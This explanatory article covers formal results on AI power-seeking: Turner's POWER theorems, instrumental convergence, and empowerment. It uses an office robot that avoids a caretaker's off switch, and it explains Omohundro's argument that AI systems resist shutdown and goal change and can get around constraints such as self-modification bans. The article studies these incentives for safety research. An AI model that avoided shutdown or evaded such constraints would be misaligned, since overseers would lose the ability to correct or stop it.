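# How the design of an agent's action space affects power-seeking and the difficulty of training it away

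## What do power-seeking and action space mean?

In AI safety research, power-seeking means choosing actions that increase an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a chess program, a robot, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can choose from at each step. For example, a thermostat can only turn the heat on or off, while a language model with access to a command line can type any command.

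Researchers worry about power-seeking because money, computing time and continued operation help with many different goals, so an agent might pursue them whatever its designers asked for. Action spaces matter here because they have grown. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes a move from predefined function calls towards agents writing their own code and controlling the screen directly. An agent that can do more things, or the same things in smaller steps, may have more ways to gain power, and developers may then find power-seeking harder to train away, but neither is guaranteed.

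### An office robot with an off switch

A delivery robot stands in an office corridor at the end of the day. One door leads to the mailroom and another to the kitchen. Both doors lock behind the robot, but an inner door joins the two rooms. A caretaker switches off any robot that idles in the corridor, though the caretaker forgets one time in ten.

The standard model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. This robot has four states (corridor, mailroom, kitchen, off) and three actions (wait, go to the mailroom, go to the kitchen). Waiting in the corridor leads to "off" with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the corridor with probability 0.1. Once the robot is off, every action leads back to "off",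 which makes "off" a terminal state.

A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Three actions and four states give 3⁴ = 81 policies, but many of them have the same effect. In the mailroom, for instance, "wait" and "go to the mailroom" do the same thing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call two actions equivalent at a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. If equivalent actions count as one, the robot has three choices in the corridor, two in each room and one when it is off, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 policies that differ in effect.

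Rewards are numbers that score what happens, and the best policy is the one that collects the most reward on average. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends in the mailroom, and a single 3 when the caretaker switches it off, because the office saves electricity. With γ = 0.5, staying in the mailroom is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Waiting in the corridor is worth at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the best policy is to wait and let the caretaker press the switch. With γ = 0.9, staying in the mailroom is worth 10, and a robot that waits even once can expect no more than 3.6. The rewards are the same, but the best policy is now to leave the corridor at once.

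Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues give the examples that money helps with many goals and that a physically restrained person can pursue very few. Their formal measure, POWER, averages how well an optimal agent could do from a given state across many reward functions. They also define power-seeking as a comparison between actions. A robot seeks more power by going to the mailroom than by waiting for the caretaker, because from the mailroom it can still serve goals that involve either room. The comparison is about where an action leads and doesn't assume that the robot desires power, so a robot that only wants to sort letters still seeks power in this sense when it moves out of the caretaker's reach.

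### Why different goals lead to the same means

In an early paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess robot. A robot that has been turned off can't play chess, so almost any action that keeps it running serves its goal better than one that lets it be turned off (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The same reasoning favors acquiring resources, since space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal. A shorter version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), applied the argument to copying oneself, improving one's algorithms and resisting a change of goal. Omohundro conceded exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but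 thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some instrumental values are convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, but we don't say they have a drive to do it. He added that resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or whose competitors have already taken them.

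Bostrom cautioned that although the convergent values are predictable, the specific actions are not, because a capable agent may find ways of pursuing those values that do not occur to its designers. Omohundro had drawn a practical conclusion from much the same idea. He said "There are a million ways to get around constraints", meaning too many for designers to block one by one. Suppose designers try to stop a system from modifying itself by giving it a goal that makes any change to its own code repugnant to it. The system could still build a second agent to run the modified computation, or add a new software layer on top of its original code and modify only that layer. The size of an action space would seem to matter a great deal to Omohundro's claim that there are too many such workarounds to block.

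### Four ways to enrich an action space

The most obvious way to enlarge an action space is to add actions with new effects. With a gripper, the robot can pick up the master key card in the kitchen, which no sequence of its old actions could achieve. The action spaces of language-model agents have grown the same way. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that clicks, presses and types on phone, web and desktop screens. Its designers added an action that runs commands in bash, a standard text interface to an operating system, and another that calls outside services. They also added one that asks the user for missing information, or for confirmation before a payment. This last action also has a new effect, but it hands a decision back to a person, so a larger action space doesn't necessarily give the agent more reach.

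Designers can also increase an action space's granularity, which is how finely it divides what the agent can do. The robot's "go to the mailroom" might become "go slowly" and "go quickly", or a set of wheel movements of a few centimetres each. In screen control, *ToolTok* (2026) splits cursor movement into far and close steps, so that the agent crosses most of the screen with long moves and then reaches its target with short ones. An action that takes exact coordinates is finer still. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels allows about two million possible clicks, and a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high accounts for 4,000 of them. Most programs respond identically to all 4,000, so those clicks are equivalent actions. Granularity can therefore increase greatly without extending the agent's reach. However, a finer division can sometimes add a new effect, for example if "go slowly" lets the robot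 pass the corridor's motion sensor undetected.

Granularity also applies to time. A robot that decides every second makes 3,600 decisions in an hour, against 60 for a robot that decides every minute, so it can respond sooner when it hears footsteps. If a designer shortens the step from a minute to a second but leaves the discount factor γ at 0.9, the robot will look ahead roughly ten seconds instead of ten minutes. Keeping the same horizon would require raising γ to about 0.998. With language models, the length of a step depends partly on how the analyst chooses to describe it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, allow a single action to stand for a sequence of simpler ones, so a script of twenty commands can count as one step or as twenty. Each command consists of tokens, the fragments of words that the model generates one at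 a time, and an analyst could also count every token as a step.

Finally, there is the interface through which the agent expresses its choice. The office might offer the robot's three moves as a menu with three buttons, or let the robot's controller request them in ordinary sentences or in a program. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with four language models on programming tasks. One interface offered bash together with seven ready-made tools for handling files and fetching web pages. The other offered bash alone. Bash commands can do nearly everything the seven tools do, so the two interfaces allow much the same actions. Even so, models with weak bash skills did better with the ready-made tools. Models that were good at bash worked well without them and at substantially lower cost, since they could combine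 several operations in one call.

The ready-made tools refused to edit a file that the agent had not yet read, and they triggered automatic checks after edits, so this is not a clean test of granularity. Fan and colleagues attribute the differences to the interface as a whole, not to the number or fineness of the actions. Other interface changes also introduce new effects. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, predefined calls are safer because they restrict the agent's scope, while letting an agent act by writing code brings a risk that its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, will fail.

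### Sequences, trajectories and outcomes

An action sequence is the list of actions the agent takes. A trajectory also includes the states it passes through, so one sequence can produce several trajectories. For example, if the robot waits once and then heads for the mailroom, it gets there on evenings when the caretaker forgets to switch it off. On other evenings, it is switched off before it can take the second action. A route to power is a trajectory that leaves the agent with more power than it had before, such as one in which the robot picks up the master key card. An outcome is a final or lasting state of the world that the agent's goal distinguishes from others.

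The number of action sequences and the number of outcomes can differ by orders of magnitude. Over ten steps, the original robot, with its three actions, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 action sequences. Each ends with the robot in the mailroom, in the kitchen, off, or still in the corridor (if the caretaker forgets all ten times). For a goal that depends only on where the robot ends up, there are therefore four outcomes. There would be more for a goal that depends on how many letters the robot sorted along the way, so the number of outcomes depends on the goal as well as the world.

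If the robot also gets a slow version of each "go" action that differs from the original only in the motor's hum, it has five actions and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, but still four outcomes. If it instead gets the gripper as a single fourth action, it has only about a million sequences, but some evenings can now end with the robot holding the key card. Whether a richer action space multiplies the ways to gain power therefore depends on whether one counts sequences or outcomes. Almost any enrichment multiplies the sequences and therefore the trajectories, including those that lead to power, but the number of outcomes grows only if the agent can bring about something new that its goal can distinguish.

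The difference matters to anyone who tries to prevent an outcome by taking an action away. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which covers the training of agents that operate phones and websites, notes that if a phone environment lacks the action that opens an app directly, developers can delete it from the agent's list. The model then typically scrolls to the app drawer and opens the app from there, reaching the same outcome through a different sequence of actions. This is useful when the user wants the app open, but it would be a problem if developers had deleted the action to keep the app closed.

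### How training produces a policy

Counting sequences and outcomes shows what an agent could do, but what it is likely to do depends on its policy, which for most modern agents comes from training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. The simplest such algorithm, REINFORCE, makes actions that led to high total reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable, as Zhang and colleagues explain. It usually compares the reward to a baseline, such as the reward the agent could expect from that state. A language model has already learned to imitate large amounts of text before this process starts, so some actions are far more likely than others before it receives any reward. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.

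A trained agent's goal may also differ from the reward. Training uses the reward to weight each adjustment to the policy, but nothing in the procedure requires the policy to represent what the designers were rewarding. Suppose the office rewards its robot for sorting letters, and all the letters are in the mailroom on every training evening. A robot that has learned to sort letters and one that has learned to sort whatever is in the mailroom will earn identical rewards, and more training on such evenings won't distinguish them. They will behave differently when somebody leaves the letters in the kitchen. Similarly, if the caretaker never walked past during training, no reward ever depended on the off switch, so what the robot does at the first encounter will depend on whatever goal or habit it happened to acquire in training.

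## Why do most goals favour keeping options open?

Even if nobody knows in advance which goal a trained robot will have, we can still ask which action would be best for most goals. Turner and colleagues studied this question for agents that follow an optimal policy. In a paper first circulated in 2019 and finalised in 2021, they proved that certain symmetries in an environment make most goals favour actions that keep more options open, which often means staying switched on. A goal here is a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there.

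### Counting options by where the agent spends its time

Because equivalent actions add nothing to an agent's options, Turner and colleagues count visit distributions instead of actions. A visit distribution records how much time a policy spends in each state, with less weight on later steps. For a given policy and starting state, the entry for a state x is

f(x) = Pr(in x now) + γ Pr(in x after one step) + γ² Pr(in x after two steps) + …

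The office robot starts in the mailroom, with γ = 0.9. If it stays there, the entry for the mailroom is 10 and all the others are 0. If it moves to the kitchen and stays, the entries are 1 for the mailroom and 9 for the kitchen. If it alternates between the rooms, they are about 5.3 for the mailroom and 4.7 for the kitchen. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. A policy's value for a particular goal is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. If the reward per step is 1 in the mailroom and 0.4 in the kitchen, staying is worth 10, moving is worth 4.6 and alternating is worth about 7.2.

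Two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good for every goal, so they count as one option. Alternating between rooms can also be left out of the theorems, because going to the room with the higher reward and staying there is always at least as good. Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if, like alternating, it is not the uniquely best choice for any goal. Once the robot is off, it has only one visit distribution, with 10 for "off" and 0 for every other state.

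### The definition of POWER

The formula for POWER is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the expected total discounted reward from following an optimal policy from state s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent cannot control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step. Without it, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

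Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The POWER of "off" is then ½, since the robot gets whatever reward "off" carries. From the mailroom the robot can settle in the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔. From the corridor it can end up in either room or in "off", so its POWER approaches ¾ as γ approaches 1. Going to the mailroom therefore lowers the robot's POWER from ¾ to ⅔. Waiting leads to "off" nine times in ten, so the average POWER after waiting is 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ¾ = 0.525. Going to the mailroom is the power-seeking action because it reduces the robot's POWER less than waiting does.

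The values ½, ⅔ and ¾ are N/(N + 1) for N = 1, 2 and 3. If an agent can freely reach N lasting outcomes, the chance that all N rewards are below x is xᴺ, so the largest reward averages N/(N + 1). Turner and colleagues prove more generally that no state's POWER can exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

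These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If the only goal considered rewards being off, "off" has the highest possible POWER. To say that "off" generally has less POWER than the mailroom, Turner and colleagues needed a statement that doesn't depend on one particular distribution.

### What "most goals" means

Their solution was to compare each goal with its own rearrangements. A reward function's orbit contains every reward function made by reassigning the same rewards among the states. Most goals favour one action over another, in the paper's sense, if, for every reward function, at least as many members of its orbit strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. The same definition works for distributions of reward functions, with each rearrangement applied to every reward function in the distribution.

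Turner gave a small example in an essay on the strength of the effect, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021). An agent can take some candy, which ends the matter, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It maximises average reward over an unlimited future, so only the outcome it ends up with matters. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals:

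| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | take the candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | take the candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | wait |

Waiting is best for four of the six, or two thirds. The full orbit also includes arrangements that move rewards to and from the starting state and the state in which the agent has waited but not yet chosen. Five different rewards for the five states give 120 arrangements, and waiting is best in 80 of them, which is still two thirds.

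The robot in the corridor faces the same choice, with "off" in place of the candy and the two rooms in place of the chocolate and the hug. If the robot maximises average reward, leaving the corridor is therefore best for at least two thirds of the goals in every orbit. The remaining goals include exceptions that Omohundro conceded, such as the goal of being switched off.

### Larger sets of lasting outcomes

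Turner and colleagues proved one version of this result for every discount factor. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set of visit distributions into part of the larger one. Under some conditions on which states each action can lead to, most goals then favour the action with the larger set. The copy must match step by step, which is a hard requirement to satisfy. The candy example doesn't meet it, because the agent gets the candy after one step but the chocolate only after two. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state, and with independent, identically distributed rewards the candy is as likely to be best as the state reached by waiting.

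Their main theorem avoids the timing problem by considering agents that maximise average reward. Such an agent ignores anything temporary, so the only options that matter are the states, or cycles of states, that it could stay in forever. Suppose one set of these lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with any lasting outcome outside the two sets that some goal could make uniquely best. Then, for most goals, it is optimal to end up in the larger set.

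For any given state, most goals therefore make it optimal to end up somewhere else, provided there is another state where the agent could stay. The agent may still pass through the given state, as a robot might idle for a moment in the middle of a room and then move on. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown entirely.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by going any other way. They keep the game's rules and vary its scoring. Most scorings make it optimal not to go left, even though most are nothing like the original.

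### The scaling law

These theorems guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set, whether that set is slightly larger or a million times larger. Turner and colleagues suspected that more complex environments have stronger power-seeking incentives, but the 2021 paper left this open. It did not establish whether the incentive is guaranteed to be stronger when the main theorem holds for a million different swaps of states than when it holds for one.

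Turner's essay argues that most goals favour keeping options open. In the candy example, waiting keeps both chocolate and the hug available. If candy is strictly best for a goal, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate gives a new goal for which chocolate is best, and swapping the rewards of candy and the hug gives another for which the hug is best. Both new goals favour waiting. Reversing a swap recovers the original goal, so the same swap can't turn two different goals into the same one. For every goal that favours candy, there are therefore at least two that favour waiting.

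In general, suppose a set B of lasting outcomes contains n separate copies of a smaller set A. If a goal makes something in A better than everything in B, swapping A's rewards with those of each copy in turn produces n different goals that favour B. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a strict preference must favour B. Including indifferent goals can only raise the share for which B contains a best outcome. The guaranteed share is three quarters with three copies and 99.9% with a thousand.

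Turner and Tadepalli (2022) published a full proof in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They revisited a small environment from the 2021 paper that has four states in which the agent can stay, including shutdown. The earlier theorem showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of each orbit, and their theorem raises that bound to three quarters. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

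The answer to the open question is therefore yes, but greater complexity strengthens the guarantee only when it adds separate copies of the smaller set to the larger one. Doubling the number of outcomes in both sets leaves the guarantee unchanged, because n depends on the ratio between them. The theorem also does not apply to action sequences themselves, since a thousand ways of reaching the mailroom still lead to one lasting outcome.

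Within those bounds, the result can apply to many situations at once. If shutdown is strictly worse than some alternative for 99.99% of the goals in an orbit, an optimal agent with any of those goals will try to avoid shutdown wherever it is. Turner notes that the agent's individual actions need not all be power-seeking in the formal sense.

The law's guarantee is slightly low when the sizes don't divide evenly. Suppose shutdown can take two forms and staying on gives 51 lasting outcomes. The 51 contain 25 separate copies of the pair, with one left over, so the guarantee is 25/26, or 96.15%. Turner conjectured that it should be 51/53, or 96.23%. This is easy to see for single states with 53 different rewards, because the highest reward falls on each state equally often across the rearrangements. The conjecture also covers options that spread the agent's time over several states, and it was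 still unproved in Turner and Tadepalli's paper and in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The two guarantees differ very little when the ratio is this large.

### How many goals benefit, and by how much

Adding options has a less dramatic effect on POWER than in the scaling law. With independent uniform rewards, going from 10 freely reachable outcomes to 100 raises POWER from 0.91 to 0.99, and going to 1,000 adds less than another 0.01. The gains are small because the best of ten random outcomes usually already has a reward close to the maximum.

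Most goals can favour an option even when the average gain from choosing it is small. Suppose one door leads to 10 lasting outcomes and another leads to 100 different ones. The second set contains ten copies of the first, so at least 10/11 (91%) of each orbit favours the second door. Yet the average gain from choosing it is only about 0.08 per step. The scaling law gives the share of goals that prefer the larger set but doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

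Even when a large majority of goals favour power, a small penalty can reverse that majority if the preference is weak. If every outcome behind the second door carried a penalty of 0.1 per step, the share of goals that favour it would drop from 91% to about 31%, again with independent uniform rewards. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies when any reward can be moved to any state, whereas this penalty always stays with the second door.

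Other measures of power do not level off in this way, so whether 100 outcomes amount to much more power than 10 depends partly on the measure. Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach, so it doubles when that number rises from 10 to 100. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER because empowerment needs an arbitrary choice of time horizon and can give two states the same score even when one offers more control over the future.

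### When the powerful state is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents don't always seek POWER, even though the definition might seem to guarantee that they do. Their counterexample is abstract, but an office can have the same features. Suppose a robot wants to settle in the storeroom, the library or the workshop. It can't stop in the hallway, which leads to the library and the workshop. The robot can go straight to the hallway or first to the storeroom, which also has a door to the hallway.

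From the storeroom the robot can settle in any of the three rooms, so its POWER there is ¾ when γ is close to 1. From the hallway it can reach only two, so its POWER is ⅔. But with independent uniform rewards, the storeroom has the highest reward of the three for only a third of goals. For the other two thirds, going straight to the hallway is better, because passing through the storeroom spends a step in a room that has less reward than the destination.

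Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean value of a state across goals, while the share of goals that favour an action behaves more like a median. The two measures agree when two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, as with doors that lock and off switches. The theorems don't support the broader claim that an agent always heads for the most powerful state it can reach.

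### What the theorems assume

The 2021 results require a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, so they don't cover a robot that can't tell whether the caretaker is coming. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

The environment must also have the right symmetry, which irregular chance events can disrupt. If entering the kitchen carried a 5% risk of permanently breaking the robot, the robot could be certain of "off" but not of reaching the kitchen. Swapping two rewards would then no longer turn the certain "off" outcome into an exact copy of the kitchen gamble. Turner expects the theorems to almost hold in environments that are almost symmetric, but he only sketches an argument for this.

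The 2021 theorems also assume that agents act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER can overstate what people are able to do in practice. For example, some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win. Turner extended the theorems to slightly suboptimal agents, though the permitted shortfall may be tiny. Turner and Tadepalli went further and replaced optimality with the condition that changing an agent's goal input can redirect its choices.

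Every member of an orbit also counts equally, although designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others. Designers usually reward features such as the number of letters sorted. Rearranging the rewards state by state can produce a goal that rewards sorting three letters, penalises sorting four and rewards sorting five. Nobody would write such a goal, and it may be impossible to express using the chosen features. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

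The theorems concern one agent's ability to reach its own goals, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. For example, a robot that slips into the mailroom avoids the off switch but takes nothing else from the caretaker. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

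Turner wrote in a 2021 essay that the scaling law begins to link the richness of an agent's environment to the difficulty of aligning the agent. In 2023 he added a note describing the essay as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because, he argued, real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

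## Does a larger or finer set of actions create more ways to gain power?

A robot on an unbounded grid moves one cell north, south, east or west per step. Ten steps give it 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 action sequences, but it can end up in only 121 cells, because the order of the moves doesn't affect where it finishes and opposite moves cancel out. Of these sequences, 63,504 bring the robot back to its starting cell, and only one, ten moves north, takes it to the northernmost cell it can reach.

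If the designer adds the four diagonal moves, the robot has about 1.07 billion sequences, 1,024 times as many as before, but the number of cells rises only to 441, less than four times as many. A single extra action can add many cells or none. With the original four moves, the robot always finishes an even number of moves from its start, because ten is even. A fifth action, "stay put", removes this restriction and raises the number of cells to 221. A second "north" button that does the same as the first adds no cells. Either addition gives the robot 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences.

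To find out whether a richer action space creates more ways to gain power, we need to count different ways of reaching the same outcome only once. A robot that wants to stand in a particular cell is no better off with 63,504 ways of getting there than with one, unless somebody blocks some of them.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a count in 2005 and called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, review the definition and the experiments that followed. The formula is:

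Empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions on A

A is the agent's sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits the sensor reading gives about the actions. The formula takes the maximum over all probability distributions over action sequences, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of how likely the agent is to do it.

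Because the grid is deterministic, empowerment there equals the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. It rises from 6.9 bits with four available moves to 8.8 bits with eight, while the logarithm of the number of move sequences rises much more, from 20 bits to 30.

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 maze and an agent that could move in four directions or stand still. The agent had 3,125 possible five-step action sequences from every starting cell, but its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst position, where it could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it could reach 46. The action space was the same throughout, so the difference came entirely from the walls.

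In another experiment, a box sat in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. When it could also sense the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, since two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. The agent couldn't tell these results apart in the first case, though Salge and colleagues stress that its pushes changed the world just as much.

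Any count of this kind therefore requires deciding which states are different. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which relates empowerment to the energy an agent uses, makes this explicit by defining empowerment relative to a time horizon and a "resolution convention". Extreme choices of either make the measure useless for comparing positions. If the maze agent looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach every cell from every other cell, so all positions score the same. They also score the same if the agent can sense every action it has ever taken, because each sequence then ends in a different sensor state, and empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of sequences.

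Empowerment also counts effects that are irrelevant to every goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. Under one policy, the robot lets the person operate a board of seven switches but blocks every move towards a goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the robot disables the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals with certainty. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 trajectories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy,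 even though the person could not reach any goal under it.

They also simulated 1,000 random environments without useless switches. Each had 50 states, and each state offered eight actions and five outcomes, all of which were possible goals. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain the goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement between the measures fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, so counting distinguishable effects, though better than counting sequences, is a less reliable guide to goal attainment in richer action spaces.

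### Splitting outcomes evenly and unevenly

The theorems about most goals avoid this problem because they count outcomes to which a goal can assign different rewards. Suppose an agent that maximises average reward can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle in any of four lasting outcomes. Shutdown and those four outcomes all have different rewards. Across all the ways of assigning these five rewards to the outcomes, each outcome gets the highest reward equally often, so staying on is best for four fifths of the goals. The table shows how different changes affect that share.

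| Change | Outcomes if it stays on | Outcomes if it shuts down | Goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Add equivalent actions | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Add one new outcome that requires staying on | 5 | 1 | 83.3% |
| Split every outcome into ten | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Split only the outcomes of staying on | 40 | 1 | 97.6% |
| Split only shutdown | 4 | 10 | 28.6% |

Equivalent actions change nothing, however many the designer adds, because they create no new visit distributions.

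Splitting every outcome into ten doesn't change the share either. Giving the agent a more precise thermometer, for example, could split each lasting outcome into ten that differ only in temperature. Turner similarly writes in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that this kind of increase in sensor precision doesn't affect his results.

A reader of the essay replied that the ratio would change if someone expanded one side in more detail than the other, and Turner agreed. The reader was thinking of an agent that models one part of the world in detail and the rest only vaguely, so the detailed part would contain most of the outcomes. An AI system could easily be in this position, since it may know a lot about what it can do while running and very little about what happens after it is switched off. Turner said he would return to the idea when he thought about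 agents that plan with imperfect models.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the general claim. Splitting shutdown into ten outcomes changes a large majority of goals favoring staying on into a large majority favoring shutting down, even though the agent's abilities while running are unchanged. Before we accept either of the uneven splits, we have to ask whether goals can depend on the differences between the new outcomes.

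Suppose the ten versions of shutdown differ only in the position of the robot's arm when the power goes off. A reward function that depends only on how many letters the robot has sorted gives all ten the same reward, so they count as one outcome and the share stays at 80%. The share falls to 28.6% only if the arm's position matters as much as whether the robot is on or off, because that calculation allows any reward for any position.

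Many realistic cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose the four outcomes of staying on are rooms, and each room has ten places to stand. Each room has a random reward between 0 and 1, and each place adds a small random bonus between 0 and 0.1. Shutdown has one reward and one bonus, drawn the same way. Staying on is best for about 84% of goals, compared with 80% before the split and 97.6% if the forty places had independent rewards. Dividing outcomes more finely has only a small effect on the share of goals that favor staying on when the finer differences barely affect reward.

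### New actions and POWER

Adding an action can't lower POWER in any state if the old actions keep their effects. Every old option is then still available, so the best option for each goal is at least as good as before. But if a caretaker responds to a robot's new gripper by locking more doors, the old actions no longer have the same effects, and POWER may well fall.

Power-seeking is a comparison between actions, so higher POWER everywhere doesn't necessarily mean stronger incentives to seek it. The incentives depend on where POWER rises most. Suppose the office robot, with γ close to 1, gets a key to two more rooms, reachable from either the mailroom or the kitchen. Its POWER after going to the mailroom rises from ⅔ to 0.8, but its average POWER after waiting for the caretaker rises only from 0.525 to about 0.53, because a robot that is off can't use a key. The difference in POWER between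 the two actions nearly doubles.

Suppose instead that the robot gets a timer that lets it turn itself back on and return to the corridor. Being off no longer closes any options, so the POWER of "off" rises from ½ to ¾. POWER in the mailroom is still ⅔, because the door locks behind the robot, so waiting for the caretaker is now the power-seeking action. The timer lets the robot do more, but it also removes the robot's incentive to avoid the off switch.

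Turner and colleagues prove a general bound on such differences. If two states s and s′ can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

The reasoning is short. From s, the agent can always step to s′, collect the reward there and carry on with whatever is best from s′. This gives

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ) E[R(s′)] + γ POWER(s′, γ)

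and therefore POWER(s′, γ) exceeds POWER(s, γ) by at most (1 − γ) times the difference between POWER(s′, γ) and the average reward at s′. That difference can't be larger than c − b. The same argument works in the other direction.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the two states are ten steps apart and the agent can reverse each step with certainty, the bounds add up to 0.1 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains or loses little POWER through actions it can reliably undo. The bound would not apply if the robot's timer failed half the time and left the robot off for good.

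Extra routes to the same destinations can also raise POWER, though usually by less than new destinations do. In an office version of the example Turner and colleagues use against empowerment, a robot passes through one of two lobbies to reach one of two rooms. In the first building, each lobby leads to a different room, while in the second, each lobby leads to both rooms. The robot has the same number of possible locations after one step or two in both buildings, but only the second lets it choose the higher-reward lobby and the higher-reward room independently. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, its POWER at the entrance is about 0.65 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. The difference vanishes as γ approaches 1, because the lobby's reward then contributes almost nothing to POWER.

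### Is the list of outcomes a matter of choice?

Since uneven splits can reverse the result, it matters who decides how to divide the outcomes. Turner debated this in 2021 with two readers, Adam Shimi and a commenter who went by Ofer. The debate began with an objection to the Pac-Man example, in which Turner and colleagues treat the screen after the player's death as one lasting outcome. Somebody could claim that this screen is actually five googolplex different outcomes that look alike, where a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Most goals would then make it optimal to die immediately.

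Turner replied that analysts can't draw the states however they like. A real agent receives observations and produces actions in particular encodings, which determine the model together with the way the environment responds. The claim that death is five googolplex states is therefore a claim about the agent's encoding, which we can check, and it is false for Pac-Man. Reward functions would also have to be able to distinguish all those versions of death. Turner accepted that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

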